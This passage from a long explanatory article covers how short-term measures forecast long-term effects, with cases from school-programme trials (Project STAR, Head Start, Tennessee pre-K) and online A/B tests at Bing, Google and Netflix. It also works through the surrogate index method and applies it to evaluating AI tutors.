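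The marks also had to come from someone other than the teacher under evaluation. Joint marking met this requirement in calculus. In later courses, other professors taught and examined the students. Students were randomly assigned to these professors, so each calculus professor's former students had a similar mix of strict and lenient markers. The calculus professors also had no copies of the later exam papers, so they could not drill students on them.

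A school comparing two AI study helpers could copy most of this with an exam it already gives. It would randomly assign students to a helper, have all of them sit the exam, including those who had stopped using the helper, and not tell the markers which helper each student had used. Some trials of AI tutors since 2024 have included a test without AI, but a test in the same session, like Roediger and Karpicke's test after five minutes, may not show what students will remember later.

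## 2009 to 2024: school gains that faded, returned or reversed

Suppose the students who used version B of the AI study helper finish the year five marks ahead, and the school then withdraws both versions. Their lead may last, or it may fade until the two groups score the same. It may also fade from their marks but return in another outcome, such as college attendance, or it may reverse, so that they fall behind. Trials of school programmes have produced all four results, most often fading.

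### How fast gains fade

Fade-out is a change in the gap between two groups, so it can happen when nobody forgets anything. Children who learned the alphabet in preschool still know it two years later, but by then the other children know it too. Some educators call this "catch-up" and welcome it. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), who have studied fade-out for a decade, think "catch-up" is misleading. Once the groups in a randomised trial are level, the treated children have the same skills they would have had without taking part.

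Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, pooled 87 randomised trials of programmes for children and teenagers, covering subjects from reading to drug use. They compared results on the same measure at the end of each programme and later. The average effect was 0.30 SD at the end, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later and 0.07 SD after one to two years, although fewer trials reported the later results. For the first follow-up, the best-fitting line was

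later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × first effect

This forecasts that an effect of 0.30 SD will shrink to 0.20, and one of 0.15 SD to 0.13. The smaller effect keeps 86% of its size and the larger one 66%, although both follow the same line. So a programme whose modest gain seems to last doesn't necessarily prevent fade-out. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the initial effect as a rough forecast, which is slightly pessimistic for effects of this size.

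Of 199 effects above 0.20 SD at the end of a programme, 37 were at least as large at the follow-up within a year. The researchers saw no pattern among these 37, and some may have appeared to last only because chance inflated the later result.

They also made 12 comparisons to test whether fade-out depended on features such as the children's age, the length of the programme or the involvement of parents. None would have stayed significant after the simple correction for multiple tests. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues found that gains in motivation and self-control faded, as did gains in reading and mathematics. Many researchers had hoped that the gains in motivation and self-control would last longer.

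Better schooling after an early programme doesn't reliably protect its gains, because it also helps the comparison children. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics Curriculum*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found that gains faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year. But Bailey and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the benefits of Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor families, lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools.

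### Small classes, twenty years later

Between 1985 and 1989, Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers in 79 Tennessee schools to classes of about 15 or about 22 pupils, from kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages five to nine). In kindergarten, pupils in small classes scored about 0.2 SD higher on tests. By eighth grade, their lead had shrunk to about 0.05 SD.

Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, found 95% of these pupils in US tax records. At age 20, 26.4% of the whole sample were in college, and pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be there than the others. At 27, the two groups' earnings did not clearly differ, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the gain of $451 a year predicted from the pupils' early test scores.

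The effect on college looks like a comeback, but it may be the same small effect in different units. When 26.4% of people attend college, the SD of attendance, counted as 0 or 1, is

$$\sqrt{0.264 \times 0.736} \approx 0.44$$

A rise of 0.018 is therefore about 0.04 SD, close to the 0.05 SD that remained on the eighth-grade tests. An evaluator who dismissed that remaining effect would have been needlessly surprised by the college figures.

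Chetty and colleagues also compared individual classrooms. They judged each pupil's class by the classmates' test scores at the end of the year, which reflect the teacher, the other pupils and chance events such as noise outside the window. In the 2010 version of the study, pupils in a class one standard deviation better by this measure scored 6.27 percentile points higher in kindergarten and earned $483 (3%) more a year at 27. The test gain had faded by eighth grade, but pupils from the better classes still did better on measures of effort, initiative and behaviour. These measures were associated with higher earnings even among people with the same test scores.

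The researchers call this explanation suggestive. They can't tell which feature of a good class helped. The project also never clearly documented how it assigned pupils to particular classrooms, although parents' income and other background measures were balanced across classrooms. Gains in behaviour are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they usually fade too. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a programme's effect is spread thinly across many skills, relationships and opportunities, so no single test captures much of it.

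### Brothers and sisters in Head Start

In 2009 the economist David Deming reported a larger return of faded gains. He compared siblings where one had attended Head Start and another had not. The programme raised test scores by about 0.15 SD at ages five and six, but by only about 0.05 SD by ages 11 to 14. In early adulthood, though, the siblings who had attended were 0.23 SD ahead on an index that combined outcomes such as finishing high school, going to college and staying out of trouble with the law.

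Comparing siblings removes differences between families, but parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not the other. Brookings' *The long-term impact of the Head Start program* used the same kind of comparison and acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

Pages, Duncan and Bailey (2018), in *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start*, set out to repeat Deming's analysis, starting with 1,251 children who had turned four by 1990. With ten more years of data, Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect on earnings and mixed results for other adult outcomes. The estimated effects of Head Start were mostly negative among children born later, and generally close to zero when all the children were combined. The index measured in people's early twenties was also a surrogate, and its results were more favourable than the later data.

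A lottery for preschool places in Boston gives stronger evidence that an effect can return. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study of the lottery by Gray-Lobe and colleagues. Children who won a place had similar test scores in elementary school to those who lost, but went further in education as adults.

### Tennessee's preschool lottery

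Tennessee's state preschool programme gave four-year-olds from poor families at least five and a half hours of teaching a day, in classes of no more than 20 with a licensed teacher. It met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute recommended at the time. In 2009 and 2010, researchers arranged for 79 oversubscribed sites to offer places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues followed 2,990 of these applicants through sixth grade, when most were about 12, and reported the results in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (2022).

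At the end of the preschool year, the children who had attended Tennessee's programme were clearly ahead on achievement tests, especially in literacy. Their gains compared well with those in more than a dozen other states, so anyone judging by these early results would have ranked the programme among the best. Most of the lead had gone by the end of kindergarten. By third grade, the children who had been offered places were behind in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were further behind.

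| Outcome by sixth grade | Offered a place | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English score | 321.2 | 325.0 | −0.13 SD |
| Mathematics score | 317.1 | 323.6 | −0.18 SD |
| Science score | 750.4 | 755.6 | −0.13 SD |
| Any disciplinary offence since kindergarten | 27.3% | 23.4% | +3.9 points |
| Major offence, such as fighting or theft | 13.7% | 10.9% | +2.8 points |
| Special education plan | 11.7% | 8.4% | +3.3 points |

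These figures compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they attended. Of the 1,852 children with offers, 86.8% attended. So did 34.2% of the 1,138 without offers, for instance because a place came free later. The lottery therefore raised attendance by only 52.6 percentage points. If an offer affected children only by getting them into preschool, then

effect of attending = effect of an offer ÷ 0.526

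For children whose attendance depended on the lottery, the loss in mathematics was therefore about a third of a standard deviation, a large effect for one year of preschool.

The early tests covered only 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to them. In the 2009 group, just 24% of parents had agreed. Durkin and colleagues found that among the children who took the early tests, the ones with offers were also behind in sixth grade, by 0.11 SD in mathematics, so a difference in families does not seem to explain why the early gain became a later loss.

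The findings on behaviour and special education are less certain. About a tenth of the children had no sixth-grade records. When the researchers filled in the missing data with estimates, the differences in special education and major offences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while the test results hardly changed. Children in the programme also had an extra year in which a school could notice a difficulty, and a child who gets a special education plan usually keeps it for several years. Some of the difference in special education may therefore reflect earlier detection rather than greater need.

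### Why the gain might have reversed

The measured effect of a preschool depends on what care the comparison children received. The researchers interviewed the parents of 306 children who had not attended the state programme. A parent, relative or other carer looked after 63% of them at home, and 34% went to Head Start, a private centre or both. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, commented in The Hechinger Report's *A state-funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects for kids* that, for poor children, "something is not better than nothing", but almost all of these 306 children had care at home or another preschool.

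A separate study of Boston's lottery followed children to third grade. Nearly all the children who missed their first choice attended another preschool, and their test scores did not differ from those of children who got their first choice. Good alternatives can explain why a programme adds little, but they can explain harm only if they are better for children than the programme itself, which is possible. Durkin and colleagues suggest that adults have to control a room of 20 four-year-olds so tightly that the children may not learn to control themselves. Several other studies have linked group care to more aggressive or impulsive behaviour, though many did not assign children at random.

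Another possible explanation is what the preschool taught. Letters and counting are *constrained* skills, meaning that a child can master them completely, and the other children soon do. Vocabulary and reasoning are unconstrained, so gains in them might last longer. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, tested this idea on earlier trials and found no sign that gains in unconstrained skills lasted longer. Even if the idea were right, it would explain why a lead disappears, but not why the children who had it fall behind.

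Later schooling doesn't explain the reversal either, since the two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality. Nobody has yet found a convincing cause. When Durkin and colleagues published, theirs was the only randomised trial of a statewide preschool programme, and they had not registered their analysis in advance. The lower test scores are hard to dismiss, because the gap appeared in every subject and widened between third and sixth grade. It is unknown whether other states' programmes have the same effect.

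### Test scores as a guide to earnings

In their pay estimate for Bocconi, Braga and colleagues assumed that marks raised by a teacher are worth as much as any others. Data from Project STAR can be used to check this kind of assumption. Among pupils with similar parents, each extra percentile on the kindergarten tests was associated with $94 more in annual earnings at age 27. When a better class produced the extra percentile, earnings rose by $77 a year. The correlation was therefore a roughly accurate guide to the effect of a better class on earnings, even though the test gain had faded long before the pupils started work.

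Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff examined the same question on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), using school and tax records for more than a million children. They estimated each teacher's *value-added*, the amount by which pupils' scores exceed what their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. The teacher's effect on test scores shrank to about a quarter within a few years. But pupils who spent one year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher earned about 1.3% more at age 28 and were more likely to go to college.

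The main doubt is whether better teachers simply get pupils who would have done well anyway. To check, the researchers looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. When a teacher with high value-added arrived, scores in that grade rose by the predicted amount.

The economist Jesse Rothstein reproduced these results with data from North Carolina, but he found that when a better teacher arrived, the new pupils' scores from the year before also tended to be higher, which the teacher could not have caused. After adjusting for this, he found moderate bias in the value-added estimates. The estimated long-run effects also depended heavily on which background measures he included.

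Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the link with earlier scores could arise without any bias. For example, a teacher who moves up a grade may have already taught some of the same pupils and so influenced their earlier scores. The link largely disappeared when they estimated value-added from other years' data, which answers much of the objection about test scores. The earnings result is less certain because it rests mainly on comparing pupils with similar recorded backgrounds. Still, this is the best case in education for using a test gain as a surrogate, in contrast to the calculus marks at the Air Force Academy.

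### Forecasting adult outcomes

A test that works as a surrogate when comparing teachers may not work for comparing different kinds of programme. Hart and colleagues (2025) collected 29 programmes whose randomised trials had measured children's skills at the end of the programme and their outcomes as adults. The programmes ranged from nurses' home visits to charter schools, and the adult outcomes included education, employment and drug use. They asked whether the programmes with the largest early effects also had the largest late ones, as trial-level validation does for a drug surrogate.

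The effect, averaged by programme, was 0.14 SD at the end, 0.07 SD after six to twelve months, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. The typical effect therefore shrinks quickly and then stays small, unlike in the usual account of Perry Preschool, where it vanishes and then returns. In this sample, 0.05 SD corresponded to about 3 percentage points of college enrolment, which could still justify a cheap programme.

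The early effects poorly predicted which programmes would help most. Each extra 0.10 SD at the end of a programme was associated with only 0.013 SD more in adulthood, a link weak enough that it could easily be due to chance. The estimate also depended on single programmes. Excluding Perry, which had the largest effects at both times, lowered it to 0.004 SD, while excluding Higher Achievement, an after-school programme, raised it to 0.021 SD. The estimate for finishing high school was higher, at 0.036 SD, but only 12 programmes had reported that outcome.

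Measuring a programme's effect a year or two after it ends, rather than right at the end, may predict the adult effect much better. Among the 13 programmes with results from that period, each extra 0.10 SD was associated with an extra 0.094 SD in adulthood. Most of the fading is over by then, so what remains may be closer to the lasting effect. But 13 programmes are very few, and when Hart and colleagues kept only the eight that had used the same tests throughout, the figure was 0.071 SD and no longer significant. This is a reason to test students a year after they stop using the study helper, as well as on the last day.

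Measuring more than test scores may also improve the forecast. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson studied ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina. He combined pupils' attendance, suspensions, course grades and progress to tenth grade into one index of behaviour. Teachers who improved this index were often not the ones who raised test scores. A teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour raised the share of pupils who finished high school by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores. With both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' longer-run effects than with test scores alone.

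The index would be easier to manipulate than a state test, though, because teachers award the grades and schools decide on suspensions. If a school began to reward teachers for improving the index, it might get more lenient marking and fewer recorded suspensions without any change in the pupils.

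## 2012 to 2025: predicting long-term effects from several short-term measures

Jackson could forecast later results far better with two early measures of a teacher than with one. Economists have since worked out a general rule for combining many early measures into one forecast, and online companies have tried it on hundreds of experiments. These companies had a strong reason to want such a rule, because making their product worse could improve a single early measure.

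### Worse search results, more revenue

Microsoft evaluates changes to its search engine, Bing, with *A/B tests*, which randomly give each user either the current version or a changed one. During one test, a bug made Bing show very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both increases looked like progress because Bing's executives had set a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search as long-term goals.

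People who couldn't find an answer had searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers. Bing later worsened its results on purpose as a test. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users put more effort into refining their searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

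To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the total into three parts:

searches per month = users × visits per user × searches per visit

In an experiment the company decides how many users see each version, so the first part can't show which version is better. The third is ambiguous. More searches per visit may mean that people are struggling, and fewer may mean that they found the answer or gave up. That leaves visits per user as the number to raise. Suppose 100 users make 10 visits each with 2 searches per visit, or 2,000 searches in all. If a fault cuts visits to 9.5 and raises searches per visit to 2.4, the total climbs to 2,280, and only the visits reveal the damage. (For a chatbot, more visits could also be a sign of dependence.)

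### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Google had a slower version of the same problem. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning.

A long A/B test alone could not isolate the change in users' habits, because its result also includes the immediate effect of having more advertisements to click on. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so even a small variation can hide the change in habits. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

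After several months of different treatment, the researchers showed both groups the same advertisements. Any difference in clicking during this *post-period* had to come from what users had learned earlier. The researchers had also compared the groups under identical conditions before the test, to check that they started out alike.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, so the team added a second comparison. Each day they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. Both these users and the long-term group saw the new version that day, so the difference in their behaviour measured how much the long-term group had learned so far.

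For ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly the same kind of curve:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{final}}\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

Here $L(t)$ is the learned change after $t$ days and $h$ is the time it takes to reach half the final change. For example, if the final drop in clicking is 4% and $h$ is 30 days, clicking falls by 2% after 30 days, 3% after 60 and 3.5% after 90. An evaluator who knows $h$ from similar changes can forecast the final drop from the first month of data.

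*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on drove the learning. This also helps to answer the concern that the results were distorted because Google followed browser cookies, small files that identify a browser, and long-lived cookies might belong to unusual people. It is hard to see why such a distortion would depend on the quality of the advertisements.

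Each data point in the team's forecasting model came from a study of about three months, so even Google had very few, and the team preferred simple, interpretable models. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

Researchers could run the same two comparisons on an AI tutor. In the post-period, neither group would have the tutor for a few weeks, and both would then take an unaided test. The daily comparison would be between long-term users and newcomers while both have the tutor open, and it could show whether months of use had changed how people work with it.

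### How often the direction changes

Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together did not think that early and late effects often point in opposite directions. A search at Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories. They agreed on some exceptions, several of which involve the quality of what people see.

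| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait | After a month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

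Reversals were also more common in some price tests and when games charged players aggressively. Making a chatbot more pleasing seems closer to the quality cases than to changing a button's colour, so the low overall rate of reversals is not very reassuring for AI evaluators.

There are also reasons to doubt the low rate. Companies usually stop a test early when the result looks very good or very bad, so the tests that run for a long time are not typical. An effect can also keep its direction while its size changes enough to alter the decision. On the music service Pandora, the effect of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

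### Deriving the surrogate index

A company that measures clicks, visits and complaints still has to decide how much weight to give each. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) estimate these weights from old data in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated in 2019. They use two groups of people, each with incomplete data.

| | Who got the treatment | Early measures | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
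| New experiment | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Old records | Not needed | Known | Known |

The method needs three assumptions. The first is random assignment in the new experiment, or something close to it. The second is *surrogacy*, the Prentice criterion applied to all the early measures together. The third is *comparability*, which means people with the same early measures have the same average final outcome in the old records as in the new experiment.

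As before, let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the early measures and $T$ the final outcome. The average final outcome for people who get treatment $z$ in the new experiment is

$$E[T \mid z, \text{new}] = \sum_s E[T \mid s, z, \text{new}]\; P(s \mid z, \text{new})$$

The last factor is the share of people in that group whose early measures are $s$, and the experiment shows it directly. The factor before it is the average final outcome of those people, which nobody knows yet. Surrogacy says that it doesn't depend on the treatment, so $z$ drops out of that factor. Comparability says that it is the same in the old records, so "old" can replace "new". What remains is

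$$E[T \mid z, \text{new}] = \sum_s m(s)\; P(s \mid z, \text{new}), \qquad m(s) = E[T \mid s, \text{old}]$$

The function $m(s)$ is the *surrogate index*, the final outcome that the old records predict for someone with early measures $s$. The evaluator works it out for everyone in the new experiment and compares the average in the treated group with the average in the comparison group. Because of random assignment, that difference estimates the treatment's long-term effect. (In practice, the prediction also uses background facts such as age and earlier marks.)

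If the index is a simple weighted sum, $m(s) = c + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots$, the constant $c$ is the same in both groups and disappears when one average is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{predicted effect} = b_1 \Delta_1 + b_2 \Delta_2 + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is the treatment's effect on one early measure, and each $b$ is that measure's coefficient in the old records.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more believable. A school programme may raise later pay by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and an index with only a mathematics test would miss the effects through the other two. Athey and colleagues also give the example of an online shop that judges advertisements by clicks. If the old advertisements were informative, clicks were correlated with purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people who don't want the product, so the forecast of purchases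 is too high. Adding the time people spend on the shop's site should reduce the error.

But neither group includes anyone whose treatment, early measures and final outcome are all known. Athey and colleagues prove that no statistical test on such data can show that the assumptions are wrong. An evaluator needs extra data to check them.

### An omitted path or a changed coefficient

Suppose that in the new experiment the true coefficients are $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ and that the treatment also changes the final outcome by an amount $d$ that doesn't pass through any of the early measures. The true effect is then $\beta_1\Delta_1 + \beta_2\Delta_2 + \dots + d$. Subtracting it from the predicted effect gives the error:

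$$\text{error} = (b_1 - \beta_1)\Delta_1 + (b_2 - \beta_2)\Delta_2 + \dots - d$$

The $d$ at the end is the omitted path. Torcetrapib's unexplained harm was an effect of this kind. If a treatment does 0.10 SD of harm that none of the early measures picks up, the forecast is 0.10 SD too high, however large the experiment is.

The other terms come from coefficients that have changed. An error in a coefficient matters in proportion to how far the treatment moves that measure, so an evaluator can tolerate a poor coefficient for a measure the treatment barely affects. The danger is greatest for the measure with the largest early gain, which is often the reason people adopted the treatment.

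A coefficient can change because people start to target the measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity at seven days predicts activity at 60 days. If a team then raises the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, the old link no longer applies. The old records may also come from a setting that is too different. In a World Bank article, McKenzie imagines a job-training trial in Guatemala whose evaluators take the link between early and later employment from Mexican social security data.

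Old coefficients may also include the effect of help that people received later. A school might put students with good early marks into advanced classes, which then raise their final results. In the old records, the whole gain appears to come from the early marks. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) warns that the index will then exaggerate a new treatment's effect, and proposes first removing the effect of later help from the historical data.

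Hidden common causes, such as students' diligence, also distort the coefficients and are harder to deal with. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes this as a limitation of the standard index and proposes a version for such cases.

A measure can predict the final outcome even when the treatment can't affect that measure. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows this with a US job-training experiment on 445 people, using earnings in 1975, before the programme began, as the surrogate for earnings in 1978. The programme raised 1978 earnings by $1,794, but the estimate based on 1975 earnings was $1,645, or 92%, too low when final earnings were known for a fifth of the participants. A statistical check detected the problem in only 12% to 37% of the paper's random splits of the data, depending on how many final outcomes were known. With so few people, evaluators have to rely on their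 knowledge of what the treatment could plausibly change.

### An AI tutor with a misleading forecast

In a hypothetical trial, a school district gives a new AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of its students for a term. These students are 0.5 SD more satisfied than the others and score 0.3 SD higher on practice problems, which they do with the tutor open, but they score 0.2 SD lower on an unaided test at the end of term. The district wants to forecast their scores on an exam a year later, and it has records of earlier students who took that exam.

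| Early measure | Tutor's effect | Coefficient without the unaided test | Contribution | Coefficient with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +0.5 SD | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice score | +0.3 SD | 0.10 | +0.030 | 0.02 | +0.006 |
| Unaided test | −0.2 SD | not used | none | 0.45 | −0.090 |
| Forecast for the exam | | | +0.055 SD | | −0.084 SD |

An evaluator who uses only satisfaction and practice would recommend the tutor, but adding the third measure would lead them to reject it. The tutor's effects on satisfaction and practice don't change, but the coefficients on those two measures then fall almost to zero.

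They fell because satisfaction and practice scores had been standing in for skill. Among the earlier students, those who were more satisfied or did better in practice also tended to do better on the unaided test. When the unaided test is missing from the calculation, the other two measures get the credit for it:

coefficient without the test = coefficient with the test + 0.45 × extra unaided score that goes with the measure

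For satisfaction, this gives 0.05 = 0 + 0.45 × 0.11, and for practice, 0.10 = 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.18. So in the old records, a student who was one SD more satisfied scored about 0.11 SD higher on the unaided test than an equally practised classmate. One SD more practice went with a score about 0.18 SD higher.

The first forecast therefore includes an implicit prediction that unaided skill rose by about 0.11 SD, based on the increases of 0.5 SD in satisfaction and 0.3 SD in practice. Unaided skill actually fell by 0.2 SD. Multiplying the gap of 0.31 SD by 0.45 gives the whole difference of 0.14 SD between the two forecasts.

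The second forecast is better but could still be wrong. The 0.45 comes from students who had no AI, and their differences in skill had built up over years. A loss the tutor caused in one term might fade quickly, as most gains from school programmes do, and the true harm would then be smaller than 0.084 SD. If the tutor also makes students less willing to study alone, the harm could be larger.

### Nine years of employment from eighteen months

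Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme in several counties, and the employment data covered nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results for one county, Riverside, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. They tried to predict those results from Riverside's first few quarters of data and from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

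The programme raised the share of Riverside participants in work by 6.4 percentage points on average over the nine years.

| Data used | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

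Assuming after six quarters that the effect so far would continue would have given a prediction almost twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points, because in the other counties early jobs often did not last. It predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, and the true gain was $249.

The standard error was also 35% smaller than when using the nine-year results themselves. A forecast can be more precise than the real outcome because, over the following years, people fall ill, move away or lose jobs for reasons unrelated to the programme. These events add noise to the real outcome but don't affect a prediction made after eighteen months. The standard error only reflects chance variation, though, so a biased index can still be very precise. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise estimate that later turns out wrong can badly damage trust.

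Athey and colleagues also used the full data to check the assumptions. With one quarter of early data, treated people in Riverside were still 5.2 points more likely to be in work over the nine years than untreated people with the same early record. With six quarters, the difference fell to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, so surrogacy looked reasonable. Comparability failed its check, because people in Riverside had employment rates 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, and this gap is unlikely to be chance. It had little effect on the estimated treatment effect, probably because it lowered the treated and untreated groups equally and so cancelled out of the comparison.

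Without the assumptions, the data barely constrain the effect. If the evaluators drop the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter results are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they keep surrogacy but drop comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

The test was also easier than most real forecasts. The final outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so the first six quarters, a sixth of the outcome, were already known. Athey and colleagues also had the long-term results, so they could see how many quarters of data were needed for the forecast to work. An evaluator in 1990 would have seen the forecast rise from 1.1 to 6.1 points without knowing that it was about to level off. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched real long-term results, so that later evaluators would know in advance which measures to use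 and for how long.

### Nine development trials

Economists have also compared the index with measured long-term effects in nine large randomised trials in poorer countries. The index was too low by 0.05 SD on average, whichever way they calculated it. They attributed this to causal paths that the early measures missed and to faults in the predictions from the old data. They found some evidence that the errors were smaller for simpler programmes. An index that predicted well in the old data was no closer to the true effect than one that predicted poorly, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that an index will be accurate.

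An error of 0.05 SD is larger than the average effect in adulthood, 0.04 SD, of the childhood programmes that Hart and colleagues collected. The index could therefore have missed a typical benefit entirely.

The standard errors, however, were only about half as large (52%) as those from the long-term results. To see when that is worth the bias, take the typical total error as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, and suppose the bias is always 0.05 SD. If waiting for the final outcome would give a standard error of 0.10 SD, the index has a total error of

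$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.052^2} \approx 0.07$$

and is the better choice even if waiting costs nothing. If the trial is large enough for a standard error of 0.04 SD, the index's total error is about 0.054 SD, and the real outcome is better. The two are equal at roughly 0.06 SD.

Since the index was usually too low, the economists suggest treating it as a cautious estimate of a benefit. That is reasonable for programmes that probably help. But most of the effects in these trials were positive, so the estimates may have been too low because the index pulls them towards zero. If so, it would also make a harmful policy look less harmful than it is.

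### Two hundred Netflix experiments

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's recommendation system to test whether the company could decide on such changes after 14 days instead of 63. Their simple index predicted a user's average on a measure over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14 days.

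The average error was close to zero, so unlike in the development trials, the index did not consistently overestimate or underestimate long-term effects. Large errors were more common than in a bell curve, so an index can be right on average and still be far off for a particular change.

Netflix would launch a version if it had a significant positive effect. Under this rule, the 14-day and 63-day decisions matched about 95% of the time. Of the versions that passed on the index, 79% also passed after 63 days, but only 65% of the versions that passed after 63 days had passed on the index.

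Together, these figures imply that only about a tenth of the versions deserved a launch. Out of 1,000 versions, about 96 would pass on the 63-day results and about 79 on the index, with 62 passing on both. A company using the index would therefore miss 34 good versions and launch 17 that later fell short. The two decisions would agree on the other 949, but this 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a company that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day results about 90% of the time.

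However, none of the versions that the index favoured turned out to be significantly harmful. Missing good versions also matters less if Netflix can run more tests. To find as many good versions as before, it would need about 1.5 times as many experiments (1 ÷ 0.65), and with two-week tests it could run far more than that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shorter tests are probably better for the company, assuming that extra tests cost little and that their benefits add up.

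As with the Californian programme, the final outcome included the early one, since the first 14 days are part of the 63. Two months is also short compared with a school year. The result supports making quick decisions about recommendations, but it is weak evidence that satisfaction can predict exam results.

### Learning the coefficients from past experiments

Many platforms doubt that records of ordinary users can ever give the right coefficients, because hidden factors such as free time may affect both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several methods that used such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop preferred to learn the coefficients from past experiments, much as trial-level validation does in medicine.

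Comparing early and late effects across many experiments can mislead when the true effects are tiny. Suppose that chance puts a few extra enthusiasts into one group. Both its early and its late measures will be higher, even if the treatment did nothing. Across hundreds of such experiments, the estimated early and late effects will be correlated because enthusiasts score higher on both measures, not because the treatments changed anything.

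One solution is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. A real effect appears in both halves, but the chance errors in the two halves are independent. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues develop methods based on this idea in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023). They point out that adding more experiments does not remove the bias if each one stays small.

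Netflix later built a new early measure from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares launch rules based on the old and new measures, using 123 past tests that resembled the ones the company planned to run. Netflix then adopted the new measure and computed it for 257 tests. Learning an index's coefficients from past experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures, and most platforms have too few. Sigerson and colleagues still recommend running some long experiments, since even a handful can show whether an index works.

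### When the old records show who was treated

The surrogate index does not use data on who received the treatment in the old records, so it suits new treatments. If a treatment has been in use for years, the records may show who received it, which makes a different method possible. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) illustrate this method with the example of small classes in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*.

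In New York's school records, children in small classes scored 0.087 lower than others in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth, on a standardised scale. But in the randomised Project STAR, small classes raised third-grade scores by 0.181. If the two groups of children are otherwise comparable, the difference must come from how New York's schools filled their classes, for example by placing weaker students in small ones.

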